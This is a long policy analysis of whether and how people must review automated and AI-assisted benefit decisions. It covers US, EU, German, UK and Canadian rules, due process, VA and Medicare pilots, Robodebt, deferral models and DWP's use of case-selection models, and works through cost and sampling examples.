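Ho and colleagues think the letter appears to rule out most automation, including chatbots that discuss a claimant's own eligibility and tools that analyse a case for an adjudicator. But the list in the letter may cover only which people can decide claims, because the U.S. Department of Labor wrote it to tell states which work they could give to contractors once emergency staffing rules expired in March 2021. The letter also separately bars automated systems from deciding that someone committed fraud or was overpaid, which would be unnecessary if the list already barred every automated decision. This narrower reading makes the two documents consistent, but a state that relied on it would risk federal officials disagreeing. The department lists the letter as active, with no expiry date.

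Both documents require an adjudicator for the stock clerk's dispute. They conflict over the easy questions, which software handles best. If the handbook's exception holds, a contractor's staff may not decide a single work-search question by hand, even though the contractor may write the program that decides thousands of them.

The rule for food assistance is worded differently. The statute requires the personnel who certify applicants to be civil servants hired on merit. That could mean that a person must certify every applicant, or only that any person who does so must be a civil servant. The regulation allows only merit staff to interview or certify applicants, with exceptions for a few groups such as disaster victims. The federal study of the bots in Connecticut, Georgia and New Mexico took this to mean that a worker must make the final decision on every case, but Ho and colleagues point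 out that the regulation doesn't use the words "final decision".

The USDA's Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees the programme, has not settled the question. Its January 2024 guidance on advanced automation barely discusses merit staff and relies on another rule, which only requires states to report major changes. Moving a substantial amount of merit staff's work to software generally counts as a major change, unless it affects less than 5 percent of the state's applicants or participants. The merit rule still applies when demand is heavy. When states asked in 2010 how to manage rising caseloads without money for permanent staff, the service told them to give temporary workers jobs such as data entry and scanning.

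The PACT Act, the 2022 law on veterans' toxic exposure, includes the principle that automation of claims should not be end-to-end, but this is not a clear prohibition. The Independent Budget (2023), a joint policy agenda from veterans' organisations, still urged that rating specialists provide the final review and decision. VA's promises sound firmer than the Act, but VA does decide some survivors' benefits without a person. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told a House committee in 2026 that automation "will not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", GovCIO Media reported, although she was answering a question about refusals.

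When the law requires a person to decide each claim, better software doesn't remove that duty. If a state decides 100,000 claims a year and AI cuts an adjudicator's part in each to five minutes, the adjudicators still need more than 8,300 hours a year. That total is the same whether the AI's drafts contain 10,000 errors or ten. The agency can reduce it only by cutting the five minutes further, which risks making the review a formality.

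### Automation where the law leaves no choice

A provision added to Germany's Administrative Procedure Act in 2017 lets an agency issue a decision entirely by machine if another law permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment in that decision. Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, and a margin of assessment is room to judge whether a vague legal term fits the facts.

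Social benefits in Germany mostly fall under a separate code with a looser test than this bar, which is often cited as the country's rule on automated decisions. A benefits agency may automate a decision unless something about the case gives it reason to have an official handle it. It must also consider relevant facts that the claimant has supplied and the automatic procedure would miss. If the clerk lived in Germany and wrote in a comments box that her manager had agreed to a later start, an agency whose software reads only the tick boxes would have to take her comment into account some other way.

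Progress in AI has different effects under the two German rules. Under the social code, software that can understand the comments box might let an agency automate more claims, because fewer would need an official. Under the general rule, a decision that involves discretion needs an official, however well a machine could make it.

The US handbook's test of whether the facts "lead to only one conclusion" falls somewhere between these rules, and Ho and colleagues expect it to be very hard to police. Unemployment law has about 3,600 eligibility requirements, and a state can't easily work out which of them call for judgement. It can't rely on a language model's confidence to sort them, because the model may be confident about a question on which adjudicators disagree. A state could instead have several adjudicators independently decide the same 50 old files. If they disagree on many of the files,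 the facts evidently allow more than one conclusion.

Legislatures can also increase automation by removing discretion from the law, for instance by defining misconduct as three late arrivals in 60 days. But an adjudicator could not then excuse a clerk who was late one morning because the scheduling app had moved her shift.

### Someone must be able to step in

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the training and authority for the job. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits,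 although some tools that do only narrow or preparatory work are exempt.

Benefit agencies don't have to comply yet. The duties for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. Digital Policy Alert reports that the amendment has been in force since 27 July. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the category that includes benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to national authorities that weren't ready.

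Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every benefit decision, so a few officials could oversee a system that decides thousands of claims, and human review need not limit output. But the harm from intervening late grows with the number of decisions. If software issues 5,000 decisions a week and the overseers take two weeks to notice a faulty rule, the agency may have to recheck 10,000 decisions. More accurate software should make such faults rarer, but it also gives the overseers less practice in spotting them.

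### The claimant can ask for a person afterwards

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

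Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, put her case and contest the decision. Benefit agencies mostly rely on authorisation by law instead, because a claimant has no contract with the agency and can hardly consent freely if she needs the money. Her right to human intervention therefore depends largely on the safeguards in the law that authorises the automated decision.

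An agency can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of an automated process. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants would have had little protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to do so.

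The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office. If software scores the clerk's claim as probable misconduct and an adjudicator nearly always follows the score, a court might treat the score as the decision. The ruling doesn't set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. For most decisions, they lift the general ban and let software decide alone if the organisation informs the person, lets her make representations, and gives her a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which would cover many disability claims. British social security law already allowed decisions by computer under a 1998 act, which requires an official to be responsible for the computer's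 operation.

The UK safeguards apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can issue regulations that say what counts as meaningful. Accurate software makes the test harder to apply, because a careful adjudicator and one who never opens a file will both accept nearly every draft. To tell them apart, a regulator would need logs of which files each adjudicator opened, or results from drafts with deliberate errors planted in them.

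The EU may also loosen its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that human intervention could become "a formal rather than meaningful safeguard". But by March 2026 the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22's structure from its draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

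The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, keeps the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It would clarify only the contract exception, under which an organisation could automate a decision even if a person could have made it. This would make little difference to benefits decisions, since benefit claims don't rest on contracts. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can't begin until Parliament adopts its own position, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Article 22 therefore still applied unchanged in late November.

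Better software reduces wrongful refusals much more than it reduces requests for review. Suppose an agency refuses 20,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them wrongly, and a quarter of the people refused ask for a human review, so staff have 5,000 reviews to do. If new software wrongly refuses only 200 claims, total refusals fall to 18,200 and, if a quarter still ask, reviews fall to 4,550. Wrongful refusals fall by 90 percent but reviews by only 9 percent, because people the agency rightly refused can also ask for one.

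### The agency must show that its system works

Some rules require evidence about the system itself. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memo, M-25-21, on how federal agencies use AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they must stop using any system that falls short unless they have granted it a waiver.

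The memo binds VA and the Social Security Administration but not the state agencies that decide unemployment and food assistance claims. Ho and colleagues note that its predecessor didn't cover them either. States can pass their own laws, and New York did in December 2024. Its law at first required meaningful human review and regular impact assessments when state agencies used automated systems to deliver benefits. An amendment two months later replaced much of this. The amended law focuses on an inventory of the state's AI systems, disclosure of software used in employment decisions, and protection for public employees' jobs.

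In Canada, whether a person must make the final decision depends on how serious and reversible its effects are. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019 and revised in 2025, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire about each system before they use it. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, where the effects are small or moderate and fairly easy to reverse. A person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse. Departments must also test and monitor their systems.

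Level III starts just above half of the maximum score. A system that scores 58 percent would be Level III, but a 15 percent deduction for strong enough safeguards would bring it down to Level II. Accuracy has less influence, since even excellent software can seriously affect the people it refuses. A quick appeal could matter more, because a wrong refusal is easier to reverse if the claimant gets her money within weeks.

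A random sample of 1,000 claims is about as informative for a million claims as for 100,000, so a duty to test doesn't require more staff simply because claims increase. But measuring the error rate can take more work when the software is very accurate. To find 20 errors, auditors have to recheck about 1,000 claims if 2 percent are wrong, but about 20,000 if 0.1 percent are. An agency that only has to show that its error rate is below 2 percent could do so by rechecking about 150 claims and finding no errors. The amount of work therefore depends heavily on what the agency has to prove, and the White House memo sets no maximum error rate.

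### Due process for one claim

Besides these rules, US agencies have to respect the constitutional guarantee that government won't take a person's property without due process of law. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received Social Security disability benefits until the agency stopped them on the basis of medical reports and his written answers. He argued that he should have had a hearing first. To decide whether a person is entitled to an extra safeguard like this, a court weighs:

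- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive the person of it, and how much the extra safeguard would probably reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

The Court ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that disability benefits don't depend on financial need and that the decisions rest largely on doctors' reports. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare, because recipients might have nothing else to live on and the decisions often depended on whether someone was telling the truth. Justice Brennan, who dissented in Eldridge's case, pointed out that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession.

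Suppose software refuses the stock clerk's claim for misconduct, and she argues that a person should have reviewed the refusal before it took effect. She has a strong private interest, since the benefits replace her wages. Her legal position is a little weaker than Eldridge's because he was already receiving benefits, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether applicants have the same protection. Federal law separately entitles anyone whose unemployment claim a state denies to a fair hearing, but that hearing comes after the refusal.

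The risk of error also favours her, because deciding whether her manager agreed to a later start depends on whom to believe, as the decisions in the welfare cases did. If 20 percent of the software's refusals in such disputes are wrong and a reviewer corrects half of those, reviewing 1,000 refusals restores benefits to 100 people. At 21 minutes a claim, this takes 350 hours, or three and a half hours for each person helped. If only 2 percent are wrong, the same review helps ten people, at 35 hours each.

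The government's costs include the reviewer's mistakes. If she wrongly changes 3 percent of the correct refusals, she approves 24 ineligible people when the software errs on 20 percent and 29 when it errs on 2 percent. The break-even formula counts these approvals the same as wrongful refusals, but they count differently under *Mathews* because paying an ineligible person deprives no claimant of anything. Due process could therefore require a review even if it increases the total number of errors. The clerk would have a good argument if the software gets 20 percent of these refusals wrong, but a poor one at 2 percent if she could get an appeal hearing within a few weeks.

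A lot depends on which claims the court groups together. In *Mathews*, the Court judged the procedure by how it worked in typical cases, not in rare exceptions. An agency could say that its software errs on only 2.9 percent of all claims, while the clerk would point out that it errs on 20 percent of disputed dismissals. *Mathews* involved a similar dispute over statistics, since the share of decisions that the agency later reversed was 3.3 percent or 58.6 percent, depending on which decisions one counted.

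A court can't estimate the risk if the agency has never measured it. Ho and colleagues argue that due process therefore obliges agencies to evaluate their systems. Lawsuits are a slow substitute for evaluation. After nearly a decade of litigation over Michigan's fraud system, more than 8,000 people shared a $20 million settlement, or roughly $2,500 each. The contractors who built the $47 million system paid $180,000 in a federal settlement.

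## Automatic approvals with human review of refusals

In one-sided automation, an agency's software can approve claims on its own, but a person makes every refusal. Like due process, this protects people from wrongly losing benefits but doesn't protect the government from overpaying.

Automating approvals but not refusals makes sense because a wrongful refusal usually harms the claimant more than a wrongful payment of the same size harms the programme, and because approvals are often the easier cases. Software can handle the claims where its mistakes do the least damage, which gives staff more time for the rest.

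### Whether the argument holds

If the stock clerk wrongly loses $300 a week, she may lose her home. If the agency wrongly pays someone else $300 a week, the cost is spread over every employer in the state. The premise is convincing for a single claim, but small losses add up. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts improper payments in traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, at $34 billion in 2026, or 7.3 percent of its payments. (Some of that is missing paperwork rather than money wasted.)

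The difference in harm is also a better argument against automatic refusals than for automatic approvals. When software is unsure about a claim, it can send the claim to a person instead of paying it. That check is worth making if

ecL > R + D

where e is the chance that the software's approval would be wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer would notice, L is the loss from a wrong approval, R is the cost of the review and D is the harm from the delay. Suppose a wrong approval costs $6,000, the reviewer catches half of them, the review costs $30 and the delay does another $30 of harm. The check is then worthwhile only if more than 2 percent of such approvals would be wrong. The true threshold is a little higher, because the reviewer will also refuse some people who qualify.

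Approvals may be easier to automate than refusals, even though software has to establish that the claimant meets every condition to approve a claim, while one failed condition is enough for a refusal. Approvals usually rest on existing evidence, such as a wage record or a letter from the employer confirming that it had no work. Refusals often rest on missing evidence, and software can't easily tell whether a record is missing because the claimant never earned the wages or because someone forgot to file it.

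Wrong approvals are also hard to find, because almost nobody appeals them. An employer can object when a former worker gets unemployment benefits, but most benefit claims have no opponent. Few people appeal refusals either. Patil and Hoadley report that patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, appealed only 11.7 percent of refusals in 2023. Still, some wrongful refusals reach an appeal, whereas a wrongful payment can continue for years until an audit finds it.

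The agency may then want its money back. If software wrongly pays the clerk $300 a week for 20 weeks, she owes $6,000 that she has already spent on rent. A prompt refusal might have hurt her less, since she could have looked for other help. The first premise therefore depends on who pays for the software's mistakes. It holds best if the agency writes off the debt unless the claimant lied.

### Survivors' benefits at VA

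For years, VA has used one-sided automation for the monthly benefit it pays to the families of veterans whose deaths resulted from their military service. Software extracts data from the application and the death certificate, then applies fixed rules. If the claim meets all of them, the software writes the decision, authorises the payment and notifies the family without any person taking part. It sends every other claim to staff.

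VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) dates this system to May 2020. VA says it started automating these decisions in November 2019, and those on a related kind of survivors' claim in 2014. A fault report that a VA analyst filed in April 2020 fits VA's account better.

The software granted about 8,100 claims between September 2023 and August 2024, and VA OIG examined 160 of them. The evidence supported most of the grants. Nine had errors that affected payments, from which VA OIG projected that at least 2 percent of all the grants led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. Those figures are deliberately cautious. The central estimates are about 5 percent and $6.7 million, but they are imprecise because they are based on only nine cases.

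*A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a case in which the system took two days to approve $22,692 for a family that hadn't shown it was eligible. The software had linked hypertension to pulmonary hypertension, a different condition, without the required medical opinion.

VA OIG's total includes underpayments, although Nieberg describes the improper payments as overpayments. The software sometimes chose the wrong start date or left out an allowance for a caregiver. Software that can only approve claims can therefore still refuse part of one by paying the family less than it is due. To ensure that staff make every refusal, VA would also have to send them any claim where the form suggests that the family might qualify for more.

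Nearly all the decisions or letters were defective in some other way. None of the 160 decisions listed the evidence properly, and 145 of the letters left out "favorable findings". These are facts VA has decided in the family's favour, such as that military service caused the death, and they bind VA if it looks at the claim again. Other faults were trivial, such as information in the wrong order on an internal form.

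VA could have fixed the evidence lists early on. In April 2020 the analyst reported that the decisions listed only the death certificate. VA closed the report the same month, reasoning that the letter to the family would mention the application. Its later quality checks were unlikely to raise the issue again. The checklist for automated grants covered whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the claim. Unlike the checklist for manual decisions, it did not cover whether the summary of evidence was complete.

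VA disputed several of the findings:

- It said that its automated decisions comply with the law, which sets no minimum number of favourable findings and doesn't say which document must contain them. But the letters usually referred families to a general list of legal criteria and gave no findings at all.
- It objected that VA OIG had not explained why claims involving hypertension were more prone to error. VA OIG replied that it had never concluded they were. It had sampled more of them to test a suspicion.
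- It argued that manual checklists look for variation between employees, which software doesn't have. That is a good reason to check fewer automated decisions, but not to check less of each one. The same fault appeared in all 160 decisions, so a full check of any one of them would have found it.
- Its lawyers had advised that the PACT Act's principle against end-to-end automation is an aspiration and doesn't stop VA from paying some survivors automatically. VA OIG's complaint was narrower, that VA's plan for Congress did not disclose that it was doing so.

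VA's own quality staff agreed with VA OIG about the errors it identified. Another 20 decisions from September and October 2025 had similar faults. In July 2026 VA OIG accepted that VA had revised the checklist and consulted its lawyers, but the recommendation to correct the decisions and letters remained open.

VA OIG did not audit a matching sample of manual grants, so its review can't show whether staff would have done better, but it does give a rough idea of what human review might have been worth. The central estimate of $6.7 million comes to about $825 per grant. A reviewer who caught half of the errors by value would have corrected about $410 per claim, much more than an hour of her time is likely to cost. Repairing the rules would be cheaper still. Sending every claim that involves pulmonary hypertension to staff would prevent that mistake without delaying thousands of other families.

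### The work that remains

Automating only approvals reduces staff work by less than the share of claims it decides. Suppose 60 percent of claims need one hour of staff time and 40 percent need four. Every 100 claims then take 220 hours, including 60 for the one-hour claims. If software approves all the one-hour claims, it decides 60 percent of claims but cuts staff work by 27 percent.

A manager who confuses those two figures will create a bottleneck. If the agency receives 100 claims a week and cuts its staff by 60 percent, it has 88 staff hours a week left for 160 hours of work. Staff can finish 22 of the 40 claims that reach them, and the queue grows by 18 claims a week.

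An agency's average waiting time may hide longer waits for claims that need human review. Suppose every claim used to take 40 days. Now the software approves 60 percent of them in a day, and the rest take 60 days. The average falls to about 25 days, but everyone whose claim goes to a person waits longer than before. This group includes people who qualify but have complicated claims, and everyone the agency will eventually refuse. A quick refusal can help someone who clearly doesn't qualify, because it lets her look for other support or correct a mistake on the form. Agencies should report the two groups' waiting times separately.

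Automatic approvals also change the mix of claims that reach staff. If 80 of the 100 claimants qualify and the software correctly approves 60, only 20 of the remaining 40 qualify. An adjudicator who used to approve four claims in five now approves half, and may start to expect a reason to refuse. She also knows that the software did not approve any of the claims she sees, and could easily treat that as advice to refuse, even though the software made no recommendation. Telling her which fact the software could not confirm, for example because a wage record was missing, would give her something to check instead.

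### Medicare's pilot

In January 2026 Medicare began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Doctors in six states must now request approval in advance for 13 services, such as spinal injections for pain, to be sure that Medicare will pay. Private contractors assess the requests with AI, but only a clinician can refuse one. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, an article from KFF Health News, the head of Oklahoma's contractor says that the software gives an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of cases where the clinical data support approval.

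WISeR resembles VA's system, but VA's software replaced a decision that staff already made, while WISeR added a new decision for most of these services because traditional Medicare had rarely required advance approval. Doctors have to request that approval, which is extra work even when it is granted instantly.

Many answers have taken weeks, though contractors are supposed to respond within three days. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, reports that the University of Washington's hospitals were waiting 15 to 20 days in April. A survey of hospitals in the state found that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain, waited more than seven weeks for approval of an injection, including the time spent appealing a refusal.

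Cantwell opposes the programme, and hospitals lose income when it refuses a procedure, but Medicare's own records also show delays. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing the government. They show that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that within three months of the launch, Medicare had written to four of the six contractors about problems such as backlogs and questionable patterns of refusals.

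Haste caused some of the trouble. According to EFF, Ohio's contractor told Medicare a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. This was at least the safer way to fail, since no patient would lose treatment because of untested software. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that Washington's contractor, Virtix, admitted to procedural problems in the first months but called them a natural part of a pilot.

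Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. In Texas, contractors initially approved 62 percent of requests, and the share rose to 84 percent after human review, according to EFF's lawsuit as reported by Healthcare Dive. The percentages alone don't show whether doctors received refusals before that review. If the software approved 62 percent and passed the rest to clinicians, who approved another 22 percent of all requests, the system worked as designed and those patients only had to wait. If doctors first received refusals that people later reversed, more than half of the initial refusals were wrong or premature.

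Requiring a clinician to approve refusals also doesn't ensure that the file is read carefully. James Webb, an Oklahoma radiologist, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but still received a refusal that cited numbness. If this one doctor's account is accurate, whoever approved the refusal can't have read the file closely.

The contractor that employs the clinician also has a reason to want refusals, because Medicare pays it a share of the money saved when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. The contractor loses that payment if the patient wins on appeal, but this is a weak deterrent if Medicare patients appeal as rarely as those in private plans do. EFF found that poor quality scores reduce a contractor's payment rate by only 5 to 10 percent. Automating only approvals relies on people being cautious about refusing, and this contract gives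 them a reason not to be.

The pilot has reduced treatment, though nobody yet knows whether patients needed the treatment they didn't get. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* summarises a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country. Spinal injections fell by 15 percent in the first half of 2026, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Services that Medicare had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, so the approval requirement is the likely cause. Injections fell by 21 percent in the first quarter but only 9 percent in the second, perhaps because doctors learned what the contractors wanted.

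In July, Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end Medicare's prior authorization pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, Medicare still plans to add services to the pilot, but it also plans to exempt doctors with good records from seeking approval.

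### State laws on medical refusals

Several states have written the same one-sided rule into law for health insurers. *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes two versions. Maryland and Nebraska forbid insurers to deny, delay or modify care based solely on an AI's determination. Arizona requires clinical staff to review each refusal individually and medical directors to use independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

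Because the Maryland and Nebraska rule uses the word "solely", an insurer could argue that a doctor's signature is enough to satisfy it. Arizona's version describes what the doctor must do, but neither version guarantees her enough time. If an insurer's software sends her 200 likely refusals in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each.

### When software decides against people

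Australia and Brazil show what can happen without such a rule. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran a debt recovery scheme called Robodebt. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the figures didn't match, the person had to prove the software wrong or repay the difference. Michigan's unemployment agency made the same mistake of averaging income, spreading wages evenly over a quarter.

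Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 of these mismatches a year, and the automated scheme could start that many cases in a week. Removing the bottleneck of human review let the agency apply a faulty method about 50 times as fast. The agency claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people before the government conceded that debts based only on averaging were unlawful.

Robodebt demanded repayment from people whose claims the agency had already approved, often correctly, so a law that required a person to decide only refusals would not have stopped it. Automating approvals but not refusals protects claimants only if a person must also make any decision to reduce, end or reclaim a payment.

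Brazil's social security institute, the INSS, lets software refuse new claims as well as grant them. The software compares an application with government databases and can refuse it within minutes if the records don't support it. This is hardest on people like farm workers who have spent decades on family land without a formal employer. Because they have no payroll records, an empty database is weak evidence that they never worked. They prove their work with land documents or union papers, which someone has to read.

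Under a one-sided rule, such a worker's claim would go to an official, and she might wait months for an answer. An immediate refusal can also lose her time, because an official may still have to read her papers if she appeals or applies again. If she gives up, the queue gets shorter, but nobody has checked her evidence. To measure how long people wait, an agency should count from the first application to the last decision, including any appeal.

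## Choosing which decisions a person checks

One-sided automation sends every refusal to a person and leaves most approvals unchecked. An agency that lacks the staff to review every refusal, or that worries about wrong approvals, can instead use selective review, in which people check only some decisions. The agency picks these by risk, at random or at the claimant's request.

### Where a minute of review does most good

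If review time is scarce, the agency should rank claims by the harm that a minute of review is likely to prevent, then work down the list until the hours run out. For one claim, that is

(ecH − (1 − e)fK)/m

where e, c and f are the machine error rate, the catch rate and the false override rate for claims of that type. H is the harm from a mistake the reviewer would correct, K is the harm from a mistake she would introduce, and m is the number of minutes she needs. As with the break-even formula, the result can be negative, and then checking the claim does more harm than good.

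Ranking cases by how much harm a check prevents per minute can produce a very different order from ranking them by error rate. Suppose that checking a disputed dismissal takes 42 minutes and prevents $300 of harm on average, while checking a claim with a missing wage record takes 10 minutes and prevents $120. Each week the agency receives 100 disputes and 200 claims with missing records, and it has 50 hours for review. If staff start with the disputes, because the software gets more of them wrong, they finish 71 and prevent about $21,000 of harm. If they start with the missing records, they finish all 200, have time for 23 disputes, and prevent about $31,000.

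The efficient ranking improves the total but disadvantages people like the stock clerk. Her dispute is slow to check, so she has a 23 percent chance of a review, even though the software is more likely to be wrong about her than about someone with a missing record. An agency that finds this unacceptable can reserve some hours for disputes and accept a lower total.

### Software that defers to people

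A deferral model estimates how likely the software is to be right about a case and hands the case to a person when that chance is too low. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the reviewers' backlog to the calculation. In the paper's usual example, a language model answers the same question several times, and its confidence is the number of answers that agree. If C is the penalty for a wrong answer and M is the penalty for sending one more case to the experts, including the longer waits it causes, the system should defer when the software's accuracy at that level of confidence is below 1 − M/C.

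If a wrong decision costs $6,000 and a referral costs $60, people review every claim on which the software is less than 99 percent accurate. If a backlog raises the cost of a referral to $600, the threshold drops to 90 percent. People would then review a claim at 95 percent only in quiet weeks. When the queue is full, the software decides every claim.

Adjusting the threshold for human review to match the workload is sensible for a customer help desk, but hard to defend for benefits. Two claimants with identical circumstances would be treated differently because one lost her job in a recession, when more people were claiming. An agency could keep the threshold fixed for refusals and vary it only for approvals.

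The model also assumes that experts are always right. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models a person's accuracy as changing with the work she has already done, and sets upper and lower limits on her workload. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) addresses the related problem of learning which person or system is good at which kind of case while keeping each within its long-run capacity.

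All these methods can fail when the software is confident but wrong. A language model that applies a rule incorrectly may give the same wrong answer five times out of five, and nobody finds the error because people check only the cases the model defers to them.

Bad luck can have the same effect. Suppose the software is right on 85 percent of the claims in its most confident group, and reviewers check ten of them. About one time in five, all ten will be correct. A system that concluded from this that the software was always right would stop sending such claims to people, and the errors in the other 15 percent would go unnoticed. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by making the system assume the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows. Ten correct answers out of ten are consistent with an accuracy as low as 74 percent, so reviewers keep checking these claims.

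The method still assumes that the software's accuracy stays the same over time. If a state redefines misconduct, software with an excellent record can immediately start making errors while its confidence scores stay just as high. The agency therefore has to keep sending reviewers a small random share of the claims that look safe.

### The UK's test on Universal Credit

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims its staff review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people of working age. DWP stresses that staff will make every decision on the claims the model selects.

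Choosing well matters because these reviews are slow. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reports in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) that the programme, Targeted Case Review, grew from seven staff in February 2022 to about 6,000 in 2024–25. Each completed about one review a day. DWP couldn't recruit enough people and hired a contractor, whose staff must hand a case back to DWP if it needs a decision on entitlement.

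Until now, DWP has selected cases with simple rules plus some random picks. In 2024–25 its reviewers found errors in 20 percent of cases, while its annual audit found errors in 24 percent of a random sample. This doesn't show that the rules did worse than chance, because the audit counts any error of 10p or more and the reviewers look for larger ones. DWP estimates that targeting raises the share of cases in which reviewers find errors by about 12 percentage points. If so, the same reviews would have found errors in about 8 percent of randomly picked cases. DWP could show whether the rules beat random selection by publishing the results for its random picks. The new model should have to do better than both random selection and the old rules.

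A review can harm someone whose claim is correct. Claimants have two weeks to produce evidence, and DWP can suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, 21 percent of reviews find a payment error, so nearly four in five find none. DWP had completed more than 1.1 million reviews by March 2025, but the first empirical study of the scheme did not appear until 2026. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 claimants.

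DWP also judges the programme mainly by the money it saves. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) estimates that overpayments were 8.5 percent of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26. Across all benefits, people missed out on £3.7 billion because they gave DWP wrong or incomplete information. Reviewers can correct these cases when they come across them, but a model trained to find savings isn't designed to pick them out.

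Since 2022, an older DWP model has scored requests for advances, which are early payments of Universal Credit, and sent the riskiest to caseworkers. DWP mixes in a randomly chosen control group and removes the scores, so caseworkers don't know why a request has reached them. This protects against automation bias and lets DWP compare the model with random selection. DWP found the model about three times better at identifying fraud risk.

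A model can be three times better than chance at finding fraud and still raise mostly false alarms. If 2 percent of all requests were fraudulent, about 6 percent of its referrals would be. The savings have been small too. DWP told Parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected.

The model also referred older claimants and non-UK nationals more often than the accuracy of those referrals justified. DWP could test only age among the nine characteristics that equality law protects, because too few claimants had answered its questionnaire about the others. The new model may have the same faults. DWP wants to keep some of the model's selection criteria secret so that fraudsters can't exploit them, so outsiders will depend on DWP to publish the error rates for each group.

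The same technique can direct staff towards people who need help. DWP uses another model to spot child maintenance arrangements that are about to break down, and estimates that the model keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*.

### What a random sample can measure

A random audit finds fewer errors per hour than a good risk model, but it shows how many errors there are, including the ones the risk model misses. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95 percent confidence, auditors need to check about

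n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

claims. For an error rate of 2 percent and a margin of half a percentage point, n is about 3,012. A small correction reduces this when the sample is a noticeable share of all claims.

| Claims decided in a year | Claims to check | Share checked | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,924 | 2.9% | 2,000 | 58 |
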